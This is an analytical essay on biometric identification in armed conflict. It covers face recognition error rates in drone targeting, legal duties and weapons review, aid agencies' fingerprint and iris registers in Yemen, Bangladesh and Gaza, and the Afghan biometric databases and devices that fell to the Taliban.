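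How much a check helps depends heavily on what the soldier checks. In the second row of the table, 47% of alerts are correct. Volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 67% of genuine pairs and 21% of the closest look-alikes. If a soldier compares the two faces about as well, the share of correct identifications rises to about 74%, and the unit lets the right man go a third of the time. If the soldier instead ignores the face and looks for a phone known to belong to the target, which the target carries 90% of the time and which would turn up near a stranger 1% of the time, the share rises to about 99%. These numbers are invented, but the second check does much better because it does not depend on the resemblance that triggered the alert.

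In Scenario B, the drone may see only one face because the place is secluded, so it has far fewer chances of a false match than over a crowded street. But the other people most likely to be at the woman's house are her relatives, and her sister is the person the software is most likely to mistake for her. The drone must also establish that the woman is alone, which a face match cannot do.

### The human rate of 97.53%

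Rosenzweig and Pacholska put the accuracy of human face recognition at 97.53%. They argue that if the images are good and the software's "confirmation rate" is higher than that, there seems to be no need for a human check, especially when time is short. They also note that software does not suffer from combat fatigue. Elsewhere in the article, they call human involvement the main safeguard at present and expect it to become unnecessary only when software outperforms humans even in poor field conditions. Still, the 97.53% figure cannot support their argument against a human check.

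The source cited for the 97.53% human accuracy figure is a 2017 trade press item about record results by a Chinese company, Ping An Technology. The figure comes from a 2009 Columbia University study that used *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a benchmark of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people, mostly celebrities. Ten online workers judged whether each pair of photographs showed the same person, and the researchers pooled their answers. The workers scored 97.53% on photographs cropped tightly around the face and 99.20% on whole photographs. They still scored 94.27% when the researchers covered the face, so hair, clothes and background were enough to judge most pairs correctly.

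The figure became a target for developers. In *DeepFace*, Taigman (2014) reported that Facebook's system came within a fraction of a percentage point of human performance on this benchmark. Other developers soon passed the human score. The benchmark's maintainers now warn that they published it to help research, not to test commercial algorithms thoroughly before use.

The human accuracy figure of 97.53% does not carry over to a drone. It describes ten people's pooled judgement of web photographs, while a soldier judges alone from whatever images the camera captures. Half of the pairs in the benchmark showed the same person, whereas almost everybody a drone films is not the person being sought. Accuracy on pairs is also a poor guide to accuracy in a search. If software wrongly matched 1.15% of strangers, which is one way to read RealNetworks' claim of 98.85% accuracy, it would still do better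 than the human figure. But a drone that used it to compare 200 passers-by with one photograph would flag two or three strangers on average, with a 90% chance of at least one false match. Good software with a strict threshold makes far fewer false matches, but a rule based on 97.53% would accept either system.

In a 2016 test, researchers hid the right photograph among a million pictures of strangers. Algorithms that had scored above 95% on the celebrity benchmark ranked the right person first in only about 35% to 75% of searches. Current algorithms are much better.

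The phrase "confirmation rate" also conflates a system's accuracy across many comparisons with the score it gives to one of them. A score of 98 does not mean a 98% chance of having the right man. Rosenzweig and Pacholska themselves describe an American Civil Liberties Union experiment in which Amazon's Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. The test used a confidence threshold of 80%, and Amazon responded that police should use 95%.

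On good images, software is already better than most people at comparing unfamiliar faces, so asking a tired soldier to compare the same two pictures again may add little. That is a reason to have the soldier check other things, such as whether the man's movements fit what the army knows about him or whether the file is out of date.

### Whether the law can require biometrics

Some lawyers argue that an army with this technology may have a duty to use it. Boothby thinks doing everything feasible would definitely include obtaining all reasonably available biometric data to verify that a person is a lawful target. The Canadian legal scholar Leah West makes a similar argument about face recognition, which she expects to reduce civilian casualties significantly. She imagines soldiers scanning a crowd and comparing the faces with a database of known fighters and known civilians.

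Zwanenburg accepts that the duty to take precautions may sometimes require using biometric identification, but only under conditions that few forces meet. The force must already have enrolled people in the area, so that it has records to compare a scan with. It must also be able to capture the face, gait or voice from a distance. Whether using the system is feasible then depends on the circumstances of each attack.

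The benefit that West expects is plausible but unproven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined US strikes in Somalia around the introduction of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Maven is not a face recognition system, so this is only indirect evidence. Correct identification also does not protect people near the target. New Lines' *Israel Called Its Beirut Strikes Precise. We Reconstructed Five of Them* describes damage ranging from one destroyed room to flattened residential buildings.

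A more serious objection is that the duty would encourage mass enrolment. Under this argument, an army with no database has no duty, but one that has scanned a whole province must use the results and can then cite the duty as a reason to scan the next province. Zwanenburg notes that biometric systems already encourage states to collect ever more data, and quotes William Buhrow, who wrote a book on battlefield biometrics and recommends collection "at every possible point" of contact with the local population. West's database of known civilians might also lead soldiers to regard anyone missing from it as suspect.

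She answers in part that privacy law should require little during intense fighting and more as the violence subsides, when an army would have to justify keeping the data. That limits how long the records last but does little to reduce the incentive to create them.

A narrower duty would avoid most of this. If an army already has a photograph of the person it intends to kill, and its drone gets a clear view of a face that does not match, the duties to verify and to cancel should require it to stop and check again. The army would need a record only of the target. The duty would sometimes spare the intended target, because the software can fail to recognise him, but the attacker rather than a civilian would bear the consequences of that error.

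### Acceptable by day, unacceptable at night

The legal scholar Daragh Murray gives an example that fits the evidence on image quality. An army considering face recognition to find members of an armed group first assesses the system and finds that the risk of false positives is acceptable during the day but not at night. It can then permit the system in daylight only. Murray derives the duty to make this assessment from human rights law, and Zwanenburg thinks the law of war arguably requires it too.

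In terms of the earlier table, if the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 at night, and there is an even chance that the man is among the 500 people, the share of correct alerts falls from 90% by day to 47% at night, even with the same software, list and threshold. STM advertises the Kargu for day and night use with an infrared camera, but matching a heat image with an ordinary photograph is harder than matching two ordinary photographs.

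Besides limiting use to daylight, an army could set a minimum number of pixels across the face, a maximum camera angle and a maximum age for the stored photograph, and program the software not to report matches outside these limits. The false match rate used to set the limits would have to come from tests on people from the region, because the rate varies so much by country of birth.

### Reviewing a weapon that recognises faces

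Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that this duty applies to every state, because no state may use illegal weapons. Some lawyers find too little state practice to call the duty customary law. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

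Zwanenburg does not count a biometric system as a weapon or a method of warfare, so he concludes that it does not by itself need a review under Article 36. In 2021 he knew of no state that had reviewed one. On this view, the armed drone in scenario B requires a review but the camera drone in scenario A does not, although a unit that fires as soon as the camera reports a match depends on the software just as much.

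One definition that Zwanenburg cites, however, extends "method of warfare" to the choice of targets for attack, and a system that picks people out by their faces is a way of choosing targets. Reviewing the software whenever an army plans to attack based on the software's matches would close the gap between the scenarios.

A weapons review covers a weapon's normal, expected use, not every possible misuse. For a drone sold for day and night use, the review therefore includes night use. The reviewers would need error rates measured on images from the drone's own camera, taken at the height and angle at which it will fly, and the match threshold its operators will use. They would also have to repeat the tests after every software update.

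## Aid agencies that register people by fingerprint, iris or face

When an aid agency scans people to give them food, the most serious error is failing to recognise someone who is registered, because their family can be sent home without rations. In drone targeting, the same error may save the life of a man on the target list. The agency's register can also put people in danger later if it reaches a government or army that is looking for some of those listed.

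### Why agencies take biometrics, and how a distribution works

People who flee a war often lose their papers, and some never had any. Many Yemenis lack a national identity card that could help to track benefits, according to Sikandra Kurdi, who researched nutrition programmes in Yemen (Welsh, 2019, *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen*). Agencies also need to know that the families on their lists exist and appear only once. In 2018, Uganda's government and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, used biometrics to check the country's refugees and found about 1.1 million, where the register had listed about 1.4 million.

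Donors press for such checks, particularly when money is short, according to a World Food Programme (WFP) evaluation of Yemen operations (2025). The SCOPE platform of WFP, the UN's food agency, manages assistance for more than 50 million people, according to *Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

At registration, staff record a family's names, ages and place of origin, and take fingerprints, iris scans or photographs. Software then searches the database to check whether any of them has registered before. This is biometric identification. The family gets a card. At each distribution, one member presents the card and scans a finger or looks into a camera, and the device compares the scan with the record for that card. This is biometric verification. If the two match, the family collects its ration and the system logs it. Some systems don't use a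 card. Since 2016, for example, Syrian refugees in Jordan have paid at camp supermarkets by looking into an iris scanner.

Searching for earlier registrations can produce false matches, just as searching a watchlist can. WFP planned to register 9.6 million people in northern Yemen, and comparing each person with all the others takes about 46 trillion comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, the software would report 46 million false duplicates, nearly five for every person registered. If using ten fingerprints brought the rate down to one in a trillion, there would be about 46. Each false match wrongly indicates that someone claimed aid twice, so staff should review it before cutting off anyone's food aid.

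A correct match can also do lasting harm. Kenyan rights groups estimate that at least 40,000 Kenyan citizens once registered as refugees, many of them as children whose families needed food aid. Their fingerprints are still in the refugee database, so the government has refused many of them national identity cards.

### How often scans fail

Aid agencies rarely publish how often their scanners fail to recognise registered people. The best measurements come from outside war zones, in India, where the government sells subsidised food to hundreds of millions of people and checks many of them by fingerprint or iris. In 2018, the head of India's identity authority told the Supreme Court that authentication for government services succeeded about 88% of the time. Bad connections probably caused some of the failures, and some of the people would have succeeded on another try.

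The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the effect of biometric checks on food rations in a randomised experiment covering 15 million people in the Indian state of Jharkhand. Requiring biometric authentication did not by itself reduce the amount of food that went missing, but it cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously linked an identity number to their ration record. A later reform used the authentication data to decide how much grain each shop received. It reduced losses, but also reduced what honest recipients got.

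If 10,000 families come to a distribution and 2% of them can't get a match after several tries, that is 200 families. They will tend to be the same families next month, because the causes are worn fingertips, old age, cataracts and injury. An average miss rate of 2% can therefore mean near-certain failure for a few people, including some of those least able to find food elsewhere.

Agencies deal with this by trying another finger or another trait, letting a registered relative collect the ration, or sending the family to a desk where staff check papers and photographs and can release the ration without a biometric match. If nine in ten of the 200 families get their food this way, 20 still leave with nothing. The desk is also the easiest place to cheat, so a manager under pressure to reduce fraud has a reason to make its checks strict.

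A telephone hotline is another remedy, but an internal audit by WFP (2022) found that operators of its hotline in Yemen closed calls from people who were not on the list, or no longer active on it, after explaining the standard criteria. A caller whom the system had dropped by mistake would have been treated the same way.

Having to register in person can exclude more people than failed scans do. In northern Yemen, WFP's evaluators worried that this requirement would exclude households headed by women without male relatives, because the authorities restrict women's movement. In the south, whole families had to attend, although infants, pregnant women, the elderly and people with disabilities could be exempted.

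### What the savings figures count

In 2013, UNHCR and WFP introduced fingerprint checks at food distributions in Kenya's Dadaab and Kakuma camps, and reported savings of more than a million dollars a month. Such savings are the agencies' strongest kind of evidence for biometric checks, because the money can feed other people. But the drop in claimants includes everyone who stopped coming, whether they had been using a dead neighbour's card or had a finger that would not scan. The savings would be much better evidence of reduced fraud if the agencies had traced a sample of the people who stopped collecting food.

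Biometric checks also cover only the last step of the supply chain, so they can't detect food lost before it reaches a distribution point. WFP's auditors noted that about half of its food in Yemen in 2021, some 537,000 tonnes, went straight from ports and mills to distribution points, bypassing WFP's intermediate warehouses, and that monitors had reported alleged cases of food being swapped or diverted on the way. A 2018 review for Oxfam by the Engine Room, a group that advises charities on technology, found that most losses seemed to occur before aid reached recipients.

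The scanners are still useful. Without them, WFP searched for duplicates in spreadsheets, comparing lists within a governorate but not between governorates, and people used several kinds of identity document. The auditors concluded that WFP therefore could not be fully sure the right people were getting the food.

### The Rohingya register

More than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people whom Myanmar effectively denies citizenship, have fled or been driven into Bangladesh since 2016. In 2018 UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered them, taking fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Everyone over 12 received a Smart Card, which they needed to get food and health care. Bangladesh then used this data in lists it sent to Myanmar, which was to decide who was eligible to return. By early 2021 Bangladesh had sent at least 830,000 names, along with biometric and other data.

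Human Rights Watch's *UN shared Rohingya data without informed consent* (2021) is based on interviews with 24 refugees and 20 aid workers, lawyers and other observers. All but one of the refugees said that staff had told them to register for the card and had not mentioned Myanmar. One man found out from his receipt, where a box allowing the transfer of his data to Myanmar was marked "yes", although nobody had asked him. The receipt was only in English, which three of the refugees, including him, could read. The one refugee who remembered being asked said he did not think he could refuse and still get the card.

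According to UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), staff counselled people individually in their own languages, asked a separate question about Myanmar, confirmed each family's answer at least twice and only then took a signature. UNHCR also states that families who refused received the same card and aid. But the refugees told Human Rights Watch that they had signed no form and had only answered an officer who was typing.

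Twenty-four people are a small sample of a population that large, and 21 of them were on lists that Myanmar had verified, so they had particular reason to feel deceived. UNHCR said the vast majority agreed but did not say how many refused, although it recorded each answer as a tick box. Bangladesh's lists held 830,000 names, about 94% of the 880,000 refugees UNHCR counted in June 2021. Either very few people refused, or refusing did not keep a name off the lists. The comparison is complicated because some of the lists date from 2018, before Bangladesh drew on the joint register.

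The stronger criticism of UNHCR rests on its own guidance and statements. Its guidance says that consent requires a clear understanding of the consequences, but its staff told Human Rights Watch that they had not discussed any specific risks with refugees before registering them. UNHCR also conceded that it had carried out several narrower risk assessments but not a "full-fledged" data protection impact assessment. In November 2018, while refugees were protesting in the camps, a UNHCR official told Reuters that the data was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later said that Reuters had left out the context.

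UNHCR had a serious reason to want Myanmar to see some data. Most Rohingya have no document showing they come from Myanmar, and a state that denies they belong there can refuse to take them back. A record of a family's village could support their right to return. That is a good reason to keep the record safe until the family decides to use it, but a poor reason to send it before then to the government that drove them out.

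No forced return followed, and UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that its monitoring had found no harm. But the 21 refugees on the verified lists had gone into hiding in other camps for fear of being sent back. One of them had also appeared on a Myanmar government list of suspected members of a Rohingya armed group, and feared that his approval for return was a trap. An aid register could lead to a wrongful arrest if it allowed someone to be correctly matched to a wrong record, as Abu Toha was. The lists carried thumbprints as images and not as digital templates, but this gives little protection because anyone with a scanner can convert them.

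More Bangladeshi public bodies will have access to the data through a new government database. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities*, which describes arrangements after January 2025, lists among them the ministries of foreign and home affairs, the election commission, the passport department and the telecoms regulator. According to the page, the benefits will include legal SIM cards, but refusing the processing of personal data "may lead to deregistration" and the loss of aid, depending on the circumstances. UNHCR says Bangladesh has assured the agency that it won't pass the data on to Myanmar.

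### Yemen, where the dispute was about who holds the data

The Houthis, an armed movement, control Sanaa and most of northern Yemen, where most of the people who need food live. The Jordan Times reported that WFP discovered in December 2018 that a local partner linked to the Houthi authorities was systematically diverting food. WFP's findings included falsified records, manipulated selection of recipients and food on sale in markets, according to Biometric Update's *Some Yemeni rebel leaders block biometric registration, WFP weighs suspension of aid*.

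The Houthis signed a concept note on biometrics in January 2019 and objected in April, according to slides that WFP (2019) showed its executive board. Sources told The Jordan Times that Houthi leaders had realised the system would bypass their supervision. The Houthis wanted a Sanaa-based welfare agency to run it and argued that Yemeni law did not let WFP control the data. In June, WFP announced in *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen* that it was stopping general food aid in Sanaa city, which affected 850,000 people. It kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant and nursing women.

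Alan Gelb of the Center for Global Development told Welsh that the argument for suspending food aid is that continuing without the biometric system helps nobody if none of the food would reach the hungry. He added that the case gets harder if half the food is getting through. If it was, the suspension took food from about 425,000 people for two months to stop the theft of the rest. Elizabeth Dickinson of the International Crisis Group said that many of the neediest had been getting nothing while the Houthis diverted aid to their fighters or sold it.

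WFP and the Houthis signed an agreement on 3 August 2019. WFP's *World Food Programme welcomes progress on key accountability measures* (2019) said that distributions in Sanaa would resume and that WFP would register 9 million people in Houthi-held areas. To meet the Houthis' objection, WFP would keep registration devices off the internet and hold the data in a joint server room in Yemen, according to Biometric Update's *Report weights transparency and privacy of biometrics for Yemen humanitarian aid*.

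The pilot in the north began registering people in November 2020 and had registered nearly 50,000 by the end of June 2021 (WFP 2021). It finished with about 60,000, less than 1% of the 9 million. When the auditors visited in May 2022, the Houthi authorities had not approved the next phase, and WFP had not assessed the privacy risks of registration in the north, although the pilot had already collected people's biometrics there. The internationally recognised government had stopped registration in the south in December 2021, with 1.1 million people still to register. Both sides in the war evidently wanted to control any register of the population.

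WFP kept feeding millions of people in the north using lists from 2018. In December 2023, with money running out and no agreement on new lists, it paused general food aid there for 9.5 million people. A pilot in three districts from April 2024 selected families by national identity documents and eligibility criteria, and distributions restarted there. WFP's evaluators found that severe food deprivation had increased during the pause, and that WFP had not comprehensively analysed how cutting the lists would affect communities.

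The Houthis have since detained UN staff, accusing them of spying without offering evidence. In January 2026, DW reported that WFP was ending the contracts of its 365 remaining staff in the north. That spring, WFP (2026) said that all UN activity in Houthi-held areas was still suspended and that 38 of its employees were in detention.

The 2019 suspension achieved little of its stated aim. WFP got written assurances and a pilot, but never a register. The pressure may have reduced theft in other ways, but the available figures can't show that. The residents of Sanaa never had a say in whether anyone would take their fingerprints.

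### Gaza, 2025 and 2026

Israel blocked all food from entering Gaza for two and a half months before the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF) opened its first distribution sites in May 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Israel wanted GHF, an American organisation founded that February, to replace the UN's aid system, from which it said Hamas was stealing. Israeli officials said an advantage of the change was the chance to screen recipients and exclude anyone connected with Hamas, according to RNZ (2025).

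The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation's plan promised aid with "no eligibility requirements", according to Global Voices' *A new aid regime for Gaza* (2025), but other reports said that Israeli soldiers would use face recognition to decide who could enter. The UN refused to take part. A UNICEF spokesman, quoted in Biometric Update's *Israel seeks funding for plan to require facial recognition*, said the plan seemed designed to "reinforce control over life-sustaining items as a pressure tactic".

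Fear of scanning kept some people away from the aid sites before anyone had shown that scanning was happening. In *Palestinians storm aid centres despite concerns over checks*, a story carried by Dawn, Abu Ahmed, a 55-year-old father, told a reporter that he and his children were hungry but he was too afraid to go. Hamas had told people not to go and had its own reasons for wanting the sites to fail.

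The best evidence on what the cameras did comes from two American contractors who spoke to the Associated Press (AP). Both said that American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched live footage from the sites in a shared control room in a shipping container on the Israeli side of the Kerem Shalom crossing, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One of them said that some cameras had face recognition. iNFOnews' *Takeaways from AP’s report into claims of excessive force by American contractors* reports that the AP saw video streams labelled "analytics". The security company at the sites, Safe Reach Solutions, denied gathering intelligence and said it had never used biometrics.

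The evidence that the cameras recognised faces is one insider's word and a label on a screen. There is less evidence that a scan decided who could eat. GHF handed out food first come, first served, and people ran for it, which left no room to check each person. If the contractor is right, the software was searching the crowd for people of interest, as the army's cameras did at its checkpoints, and nobody in the crowd had the chance to agree or refuse.

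In August 2025, GHF announced a pilot in which people could volunteer for an identity card and reserve food in advance. Its reasoning was that the rush for food favoured fit young men over women, children, older men and people with disabilities (Jewish Chronicle, 2025). Reservations are a sensible answer to that problem. *The Cost of Aid* (Southey, 2025) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks, which makes sense because anyone who declined the card stayed in the crowd, and Palestinians said that Israeli troops fired towards the crowds on the roads almost every day. In July, more than 200 organisations had called for an end to the whole GHF scheme (Doctors Without Borders, *MSF joins call to dismantle the Israel and US-backed Gaza Humanitarian Foundation*, 2025). GHF closed in November 2025, after the ceasefire.

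Even accurate screening would have raised a legal problem. The law of war lets a party check relief consignments and insist on supervision so that fighters don't get the food. It also forbids starving civilians as a method of warfare. A rule that excludes anyone "connected with Hamas" would deny food to civilians whom the software had identified correctly, such as a ministry clerk or a fighter's wife.

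Israel has also demanded data about aid workers. Under rules from March 2025, international organisations had to submit lists of their Palestinian employees to keep their registration. Israel said this would keep members of armed groups out of aid work. The organisations answered that hundreds of aid workers had died in the war, that Israel had not told them how it would use the names, and that European privacy law restricted the transfer. At the end of December 2025, Israel announced that it would end the registration of 37 organisations. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called this outrageous. Doctors Without Borders said in January 2026 that it would make an exception and hand over a partial list, but decided days later not to because it had not received the assurances it wanted.

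A staff list contains no biometrics, but Israel controls the Palestinian population registry, so a name and an identity number would probably be enough to find a person's photograph. That photograph could then be used to search for them with facial recognition cameras. A nurse who shares a name with a wanted man could be misidentified during the registry search, before any faces are compared.

### Whether consent can be free

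UNHCR's standard requires that people be able to refuse or withdraw "without adverse consequences". In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Zara Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that refugees might believe their aid depended on giving biometrics. Most of the refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed believed this. UNHCR would have given the same card to someone who refused, but under its own standard that is not enough if the person did not know this.

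People can freely consent to a scan if they can get the same food another way, know about the alternative, and would lose little by using it. An agency can easily test this by counting how many people choose the alternative. If almost nobody among hundreds of thousands of frightened people refuses the scan, they most likely didn't think they could.

Registration itself is unlikely to have such an alternative, because an agency needs a list of the people it feeds. In its newer wording for Bangladesh, UNHCR at least tells refugees that they may lose their registration if they refuse. An agency that can't offer an alternative should stop calling people's agreement consent and justify the data on other grounds, by showing that it needs each item and that a less intrusive one would not do. A photograph on a card may be enough to hand out rice in a camp of 5,000. Passing the data to another government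 is a separate decision that can wait until people are given a genuine choice about it.

### Keeping the record on a card

The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a biometrics policy in August 2019. In emergencies, it normally relies on its humanitarian mandate rather than consent as the basis for processing biometrics, because people who need help have little real choice. For aid distributions, it stores the fingerprint or other template on a card that the recipient keeps, and builds no central database. The scanner compares the recipient's finger with the template on the card.

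| | Central register | Template on the person's card |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else tries to use the card | The scan fails | The scan fails |
| One person registers twice | A search can find it | Nothing to search |
| The person loses the card | The scan can find the record | The person must register again |
| A government demands the biometrics | The agency has them to give | The agency does not |

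Oxfam imposed a moratorium on all its use of biometrics in 2015. In a review, The Engine Room advised Oxfam that the risks of holding such data far outweighed the benefits in almost all cases. In 2021 Oxfam replaced the moratorium with a policy that allows biometrics after an assessment of the need and the risks.

UN agencies mostly keep central registers. The UN's common data protection principles of 2018 require that processing be necessary and proportionate but set no separate rules for biometrics. According to a former senior UNHCR employee quoted by Human Rights Watch, the agency had no procedures to enforce its own policy and generally skipped impact assessments. UN agencies are immune from national courts, so refugees have little to rely on except these internal rules. *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) reports that WFP was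 preparing to renew its contract with Palantir, an American data company that also works for armed forces, although a UN audit had raised privacy concerns and WFP had not settled how it would leave the arrangement.

A card would have met the Houthis' stated objection in 2019, since neither they nor WFP would have held the fingerprints. But it would not have let WFP find people who had registered more than once, as WFP wanted to do. WFP could have accepted some double claims to feed Sanaa that summer. It had no measurement of how many there were, so it could not have known how much aid they would take.

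## Biometric devices and databases seized in Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of a state whose foreign backers had spent years recording its people's fingerprints, irises and faces. The records listed soldiers, police and judges with their addresses and relatives. In most of the cases covered so far, the danger came from misidentification, but here even a correct match could get a person killed.

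That month, current and former US military officials told The Intercept, an American news site, that the Taliban had captured HIIDE devices, the handheld units that US forces used to enrol people. Two weeks later, MIT Technology Review's *The Afghan biometric databases abandoned to the Taliban* reported that the handhelds gave only limited access to data, and that the Afghan government's own databases were the greater threat. In March 2022, Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six systems, drawing on interviews with 12 Afghans who knew them and with researchers, UN staff and US officers. The table combines the two accounts:

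| System | What it held | Where the data was | Who could search it | Taliban access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US handheld devices | Biometrics and personal details, with room for at least several thousand people on each | On the device | Anyone with the device and its password | They seized some devices |
| US central database | At least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | Servers in the United States | US forces and partner agencies | No public evidence |
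| Interior ministry biometric database | Soldiers, police, job applicants, criminal suspects; perhaps 8.1 million records | Government servers | Ministry staff | Unknown |
| Army and police payroll | About 500,000 personnel, with relatives and guarantors | Ministry servers in Kabul | Ministry staff | Accounts conflict |
| National identity system (e-Tazkira) | Biometrics, occupation, religion, ethnicity; about 6.2 million applications | Government servers | Regional offices for their own region, authorised staff in Kabul for everyone | Very likely |
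| Intelligence agency payroll | The agency's staff | The agency's Kabul headquarters | Agency staff | A former official said so |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges and their families, home addresses, cars | Probably the court's headquarters | Court staff | Judges believed so |

Only the handheld devices worked without a server. The Afghan systems' need for a server gave little protection, because the servers were in buildings that the Taliban now occupied.

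### What was in the records

Two US military personnel told Human Rights Watch that troops were using two generations of the HIIDE device in 2021. The older one kept much of its data on an internal drive. The newer one relied more on a connection but still stored profiles of people who worked on US projects in the area, including which American agency employed them. A captured device could therefore identify interpreters and guards in one district, but not everyone the Americans had enrolled.

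The army and police payroll system dates from 2016 and was meant to stop payments to "ghost soldiers", invented recruits whose wages somebody else collected. Each profile had at least 40 fields, according to MIT Technology Review, including the names of the recruit's father, uncles and grandfathers and of two tribal elders who had vouched for him. One police form asked for the applicant's favourite fruit and vegetable. Records stayed in the system after people left the service, and there was no policy for deleting them. A unique number linked each payroll profile to the interior ministry's database, which held the fingerprints.

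Accounts differ on whether the Taliban can use the payroll system. One former official told a journalist that they could. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that staff lost access a week before Kabul fell, citing technology officers at both ministries and a senior employee of the contractor. They believed that the US government had blocked the system and taken the servers out of the country. The Pentagon said at the time that the data was "not at risk of misuse" and gave no details.

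The national identity system covered far more people, but its entries were less reliable because many Afghans had foreseen that the data could be used against them. A former deputy commander registered as a farmer, and five of the judges Human Rights Watch interviewed had not given their profession. Unlike the error in Abu Toha's file in Gaza, which harmed him, a false entry in the Afghan register could save a person's life.

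### Documented use and feared use

The most direct evidence that the Taliban used the equipment comes from a former military commander. He told Human Rights Watch that Taliban forces stormed his house in early November 2021, held him for 12 days, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises. He recognised the device as a HIIDE because he had used one in US training programmes. His captors told him they were checking whether he had been in the military and would kill him if he had. They found no match and released him.

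If his account is right, the Taliban had a working device and knew how they wanted to use it, but this does not show that they could access any of the large databases. The failed search suggests they could not, since a search of the army's records should have found him. The missed match probably saved his life, though the same kind of error can deny a hungry family its rations.

Other cases are less certain. In December 2021, members of a Telegram group for Afghan judges reported that Taliban officials had arrested a judge in Bamiyan who was trying to renew his passport, and that his fingerprints had helped to reveal his profession. The report is second-hand, but it is plausible because the previous government had required a biometric check for every passport. Another judge said that the Taliban had searched for her at her mother's home, an address she believed was recorded only in the Supreme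 Court's system, but neighbours or colleagues could also have given it to them. The former commander saw Taliban fighters at checkpoints comparing people with lists of names and photographs of former soldiers and police, but such lists can be made without biometric data.

A Taliban brigade commander, Nawazuddin Haqqani, told Zenger News in August 2021 that his unit was using American scanners to access the interior ministry's database and others. If true, this would be the most serious use of the scanners, but he could also have said it to frighten opponents. In *A cautionary tale on mass data collection, from Afghanistan*, Thompson writes that sources with direct knowledge of the systems confirmed that the Taliban had gained access to the databases. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* calls their access "far from clear". Both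 could be right, because the Taliban could have the records without being able to search them by fingerprint.

The Taliban had apparently used biometrics before the 2021 withdrawal. In 2016, insurgents ambushed a bus near Kunduz, took 200 passengers hostage and killed 12, including soldiers returning from family visits. Witnesses told police that the attackers had checked identities with a fingerprint scanner. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* notes that the source of the attackers' data is unclear. A professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School suggested that sympathisers in Kabul had given the Taliban a copy of a personnel database. If so, the data had already leaked by 2016, and destroying the servers in 2021 would not have kept it from the Taliban.

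Later findings show that being identified was dangerous, but they provide much less evidence about biometrics. The UN mission in Afghanistan counted at least 218 extrajudicial killings of former officials and members of the security forces between August 2021 and June 2023, but did not establish how the Taliban had found each victim. In a review for the British government published in July 2025, the former intelligence official Paul Rimmer examined the leak of a spreadsheet listing about 18,700 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. He concluded that the Taliban could already target people if they wanted to, using data inherited from the old government.

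None of the cases that Human Rights Watch collected links a killing after August 2021 to a biometric match. This is weak evidence that no such killings occurred, because the people killed cannot describe how the Taliban identified them, and the Taliban did not answer Human Rights Watch's questions about the data.

### Why people cannot change what the Taliban hold

People can change a leaked password, but not their fingerprints, irises or face. Engineers have partly solved this problem for systems that control access. Software can scramble a biometric template with a secret key before storing it. After a theft, the operator enrols everyone again with a new key, and the old templates no longer match anything.

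Scrambling the biometric templates would not have helped the Afghans. It only works if a thief has nothing but the scrambled templates, and the American devices stored photographs and fingerprints in standard formats that other software can read. It also protects against impersonation, whereas the Taliban wanted to recognise police officers, for which they needed only an officer's record and his finger.

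A captured record also remains useful for as long as the person lives. People in hiding can change their names, move house or get new papers, but the judges told Human Rights Watch that the biometric records would eventually expose them anyway. The risk may grow as the Taliban acquire better technology. In 2025 they showed the BBC a control room in Kabul where police monitor some 90,000 cameras, using a system with an option to track people by face. Payroll and identity-card photographs would make good reference images for that system, although nobody has shown that the Taliban use them this way.

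Greater accuracy makes seized biometric records more dangerous, because it helps a government find more of the people it means to punish for serving its predecessor. By contrast, when an army is looking for a bomber, a lower false match rate protects the innocent. A farmer could still be mistaken for a soldier and killed, but such errors are rare with ten fingerprints and two irises, and correct matches are a far greater danger to the people in the records.

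### Devices for sale online

Data also leaked through the disposal of old equipment. Members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, bought six used military devices from an online auction house, four SEEK II units and two HIIDE units. CCC (2022) reports that none of the storage was encrypted and that a well-documented standard password was enough to gain access. One device, last used in mid-2012 somewhere between Kabul and Kandahar, held the names, fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of 2,632 people.

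That device cost $68, according to *For Sale on eBay*, for which Hill, Ismay and colleagues reviewed the database for The New York Times. Most of the people in it were from Afghanistan and Iraq. Many were known terrorists or wanted men, but others seemed to have worked with the US government or been stopped at a checkpoint. A buyer in Kabul would therefore have got a list of both American employees and American enemies, and the same record could endanger someone under either government.

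The club told the US Defense Department, the German army and the manufacturer what it had found. The German army acknowledged receipt, the Defense Department referred the club to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer did nothing. Two and a half months later, the researchers were able to order another device. Biometric Update's *The latest lesson on biometric data privacy could cost people's lives* points out that nobody knows how many devices remain in Afghanistan.

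The purchase shows that the military had not taken even basic precautions after the 2007 warning about a "hit list" in Iraq. The Taliban could have read a device like the one the club bought without the help from Pakistani engineers that one special operations veteran feared.

### The breach at the Red Cross

In January 2022, the International Committee of the Red Cross announced that hackers had broken into servers holding personal data that at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had collected on more than 515,000 people. These people were missing, detained or separated from their families by war, migration or disaster, and the ICRC's tracing service was trying to reconnect them. The data included names, locations and contact details. It would be just as useful as a biometric database to anyone hunting for a particular person, though the ICRC did not describe it as one.

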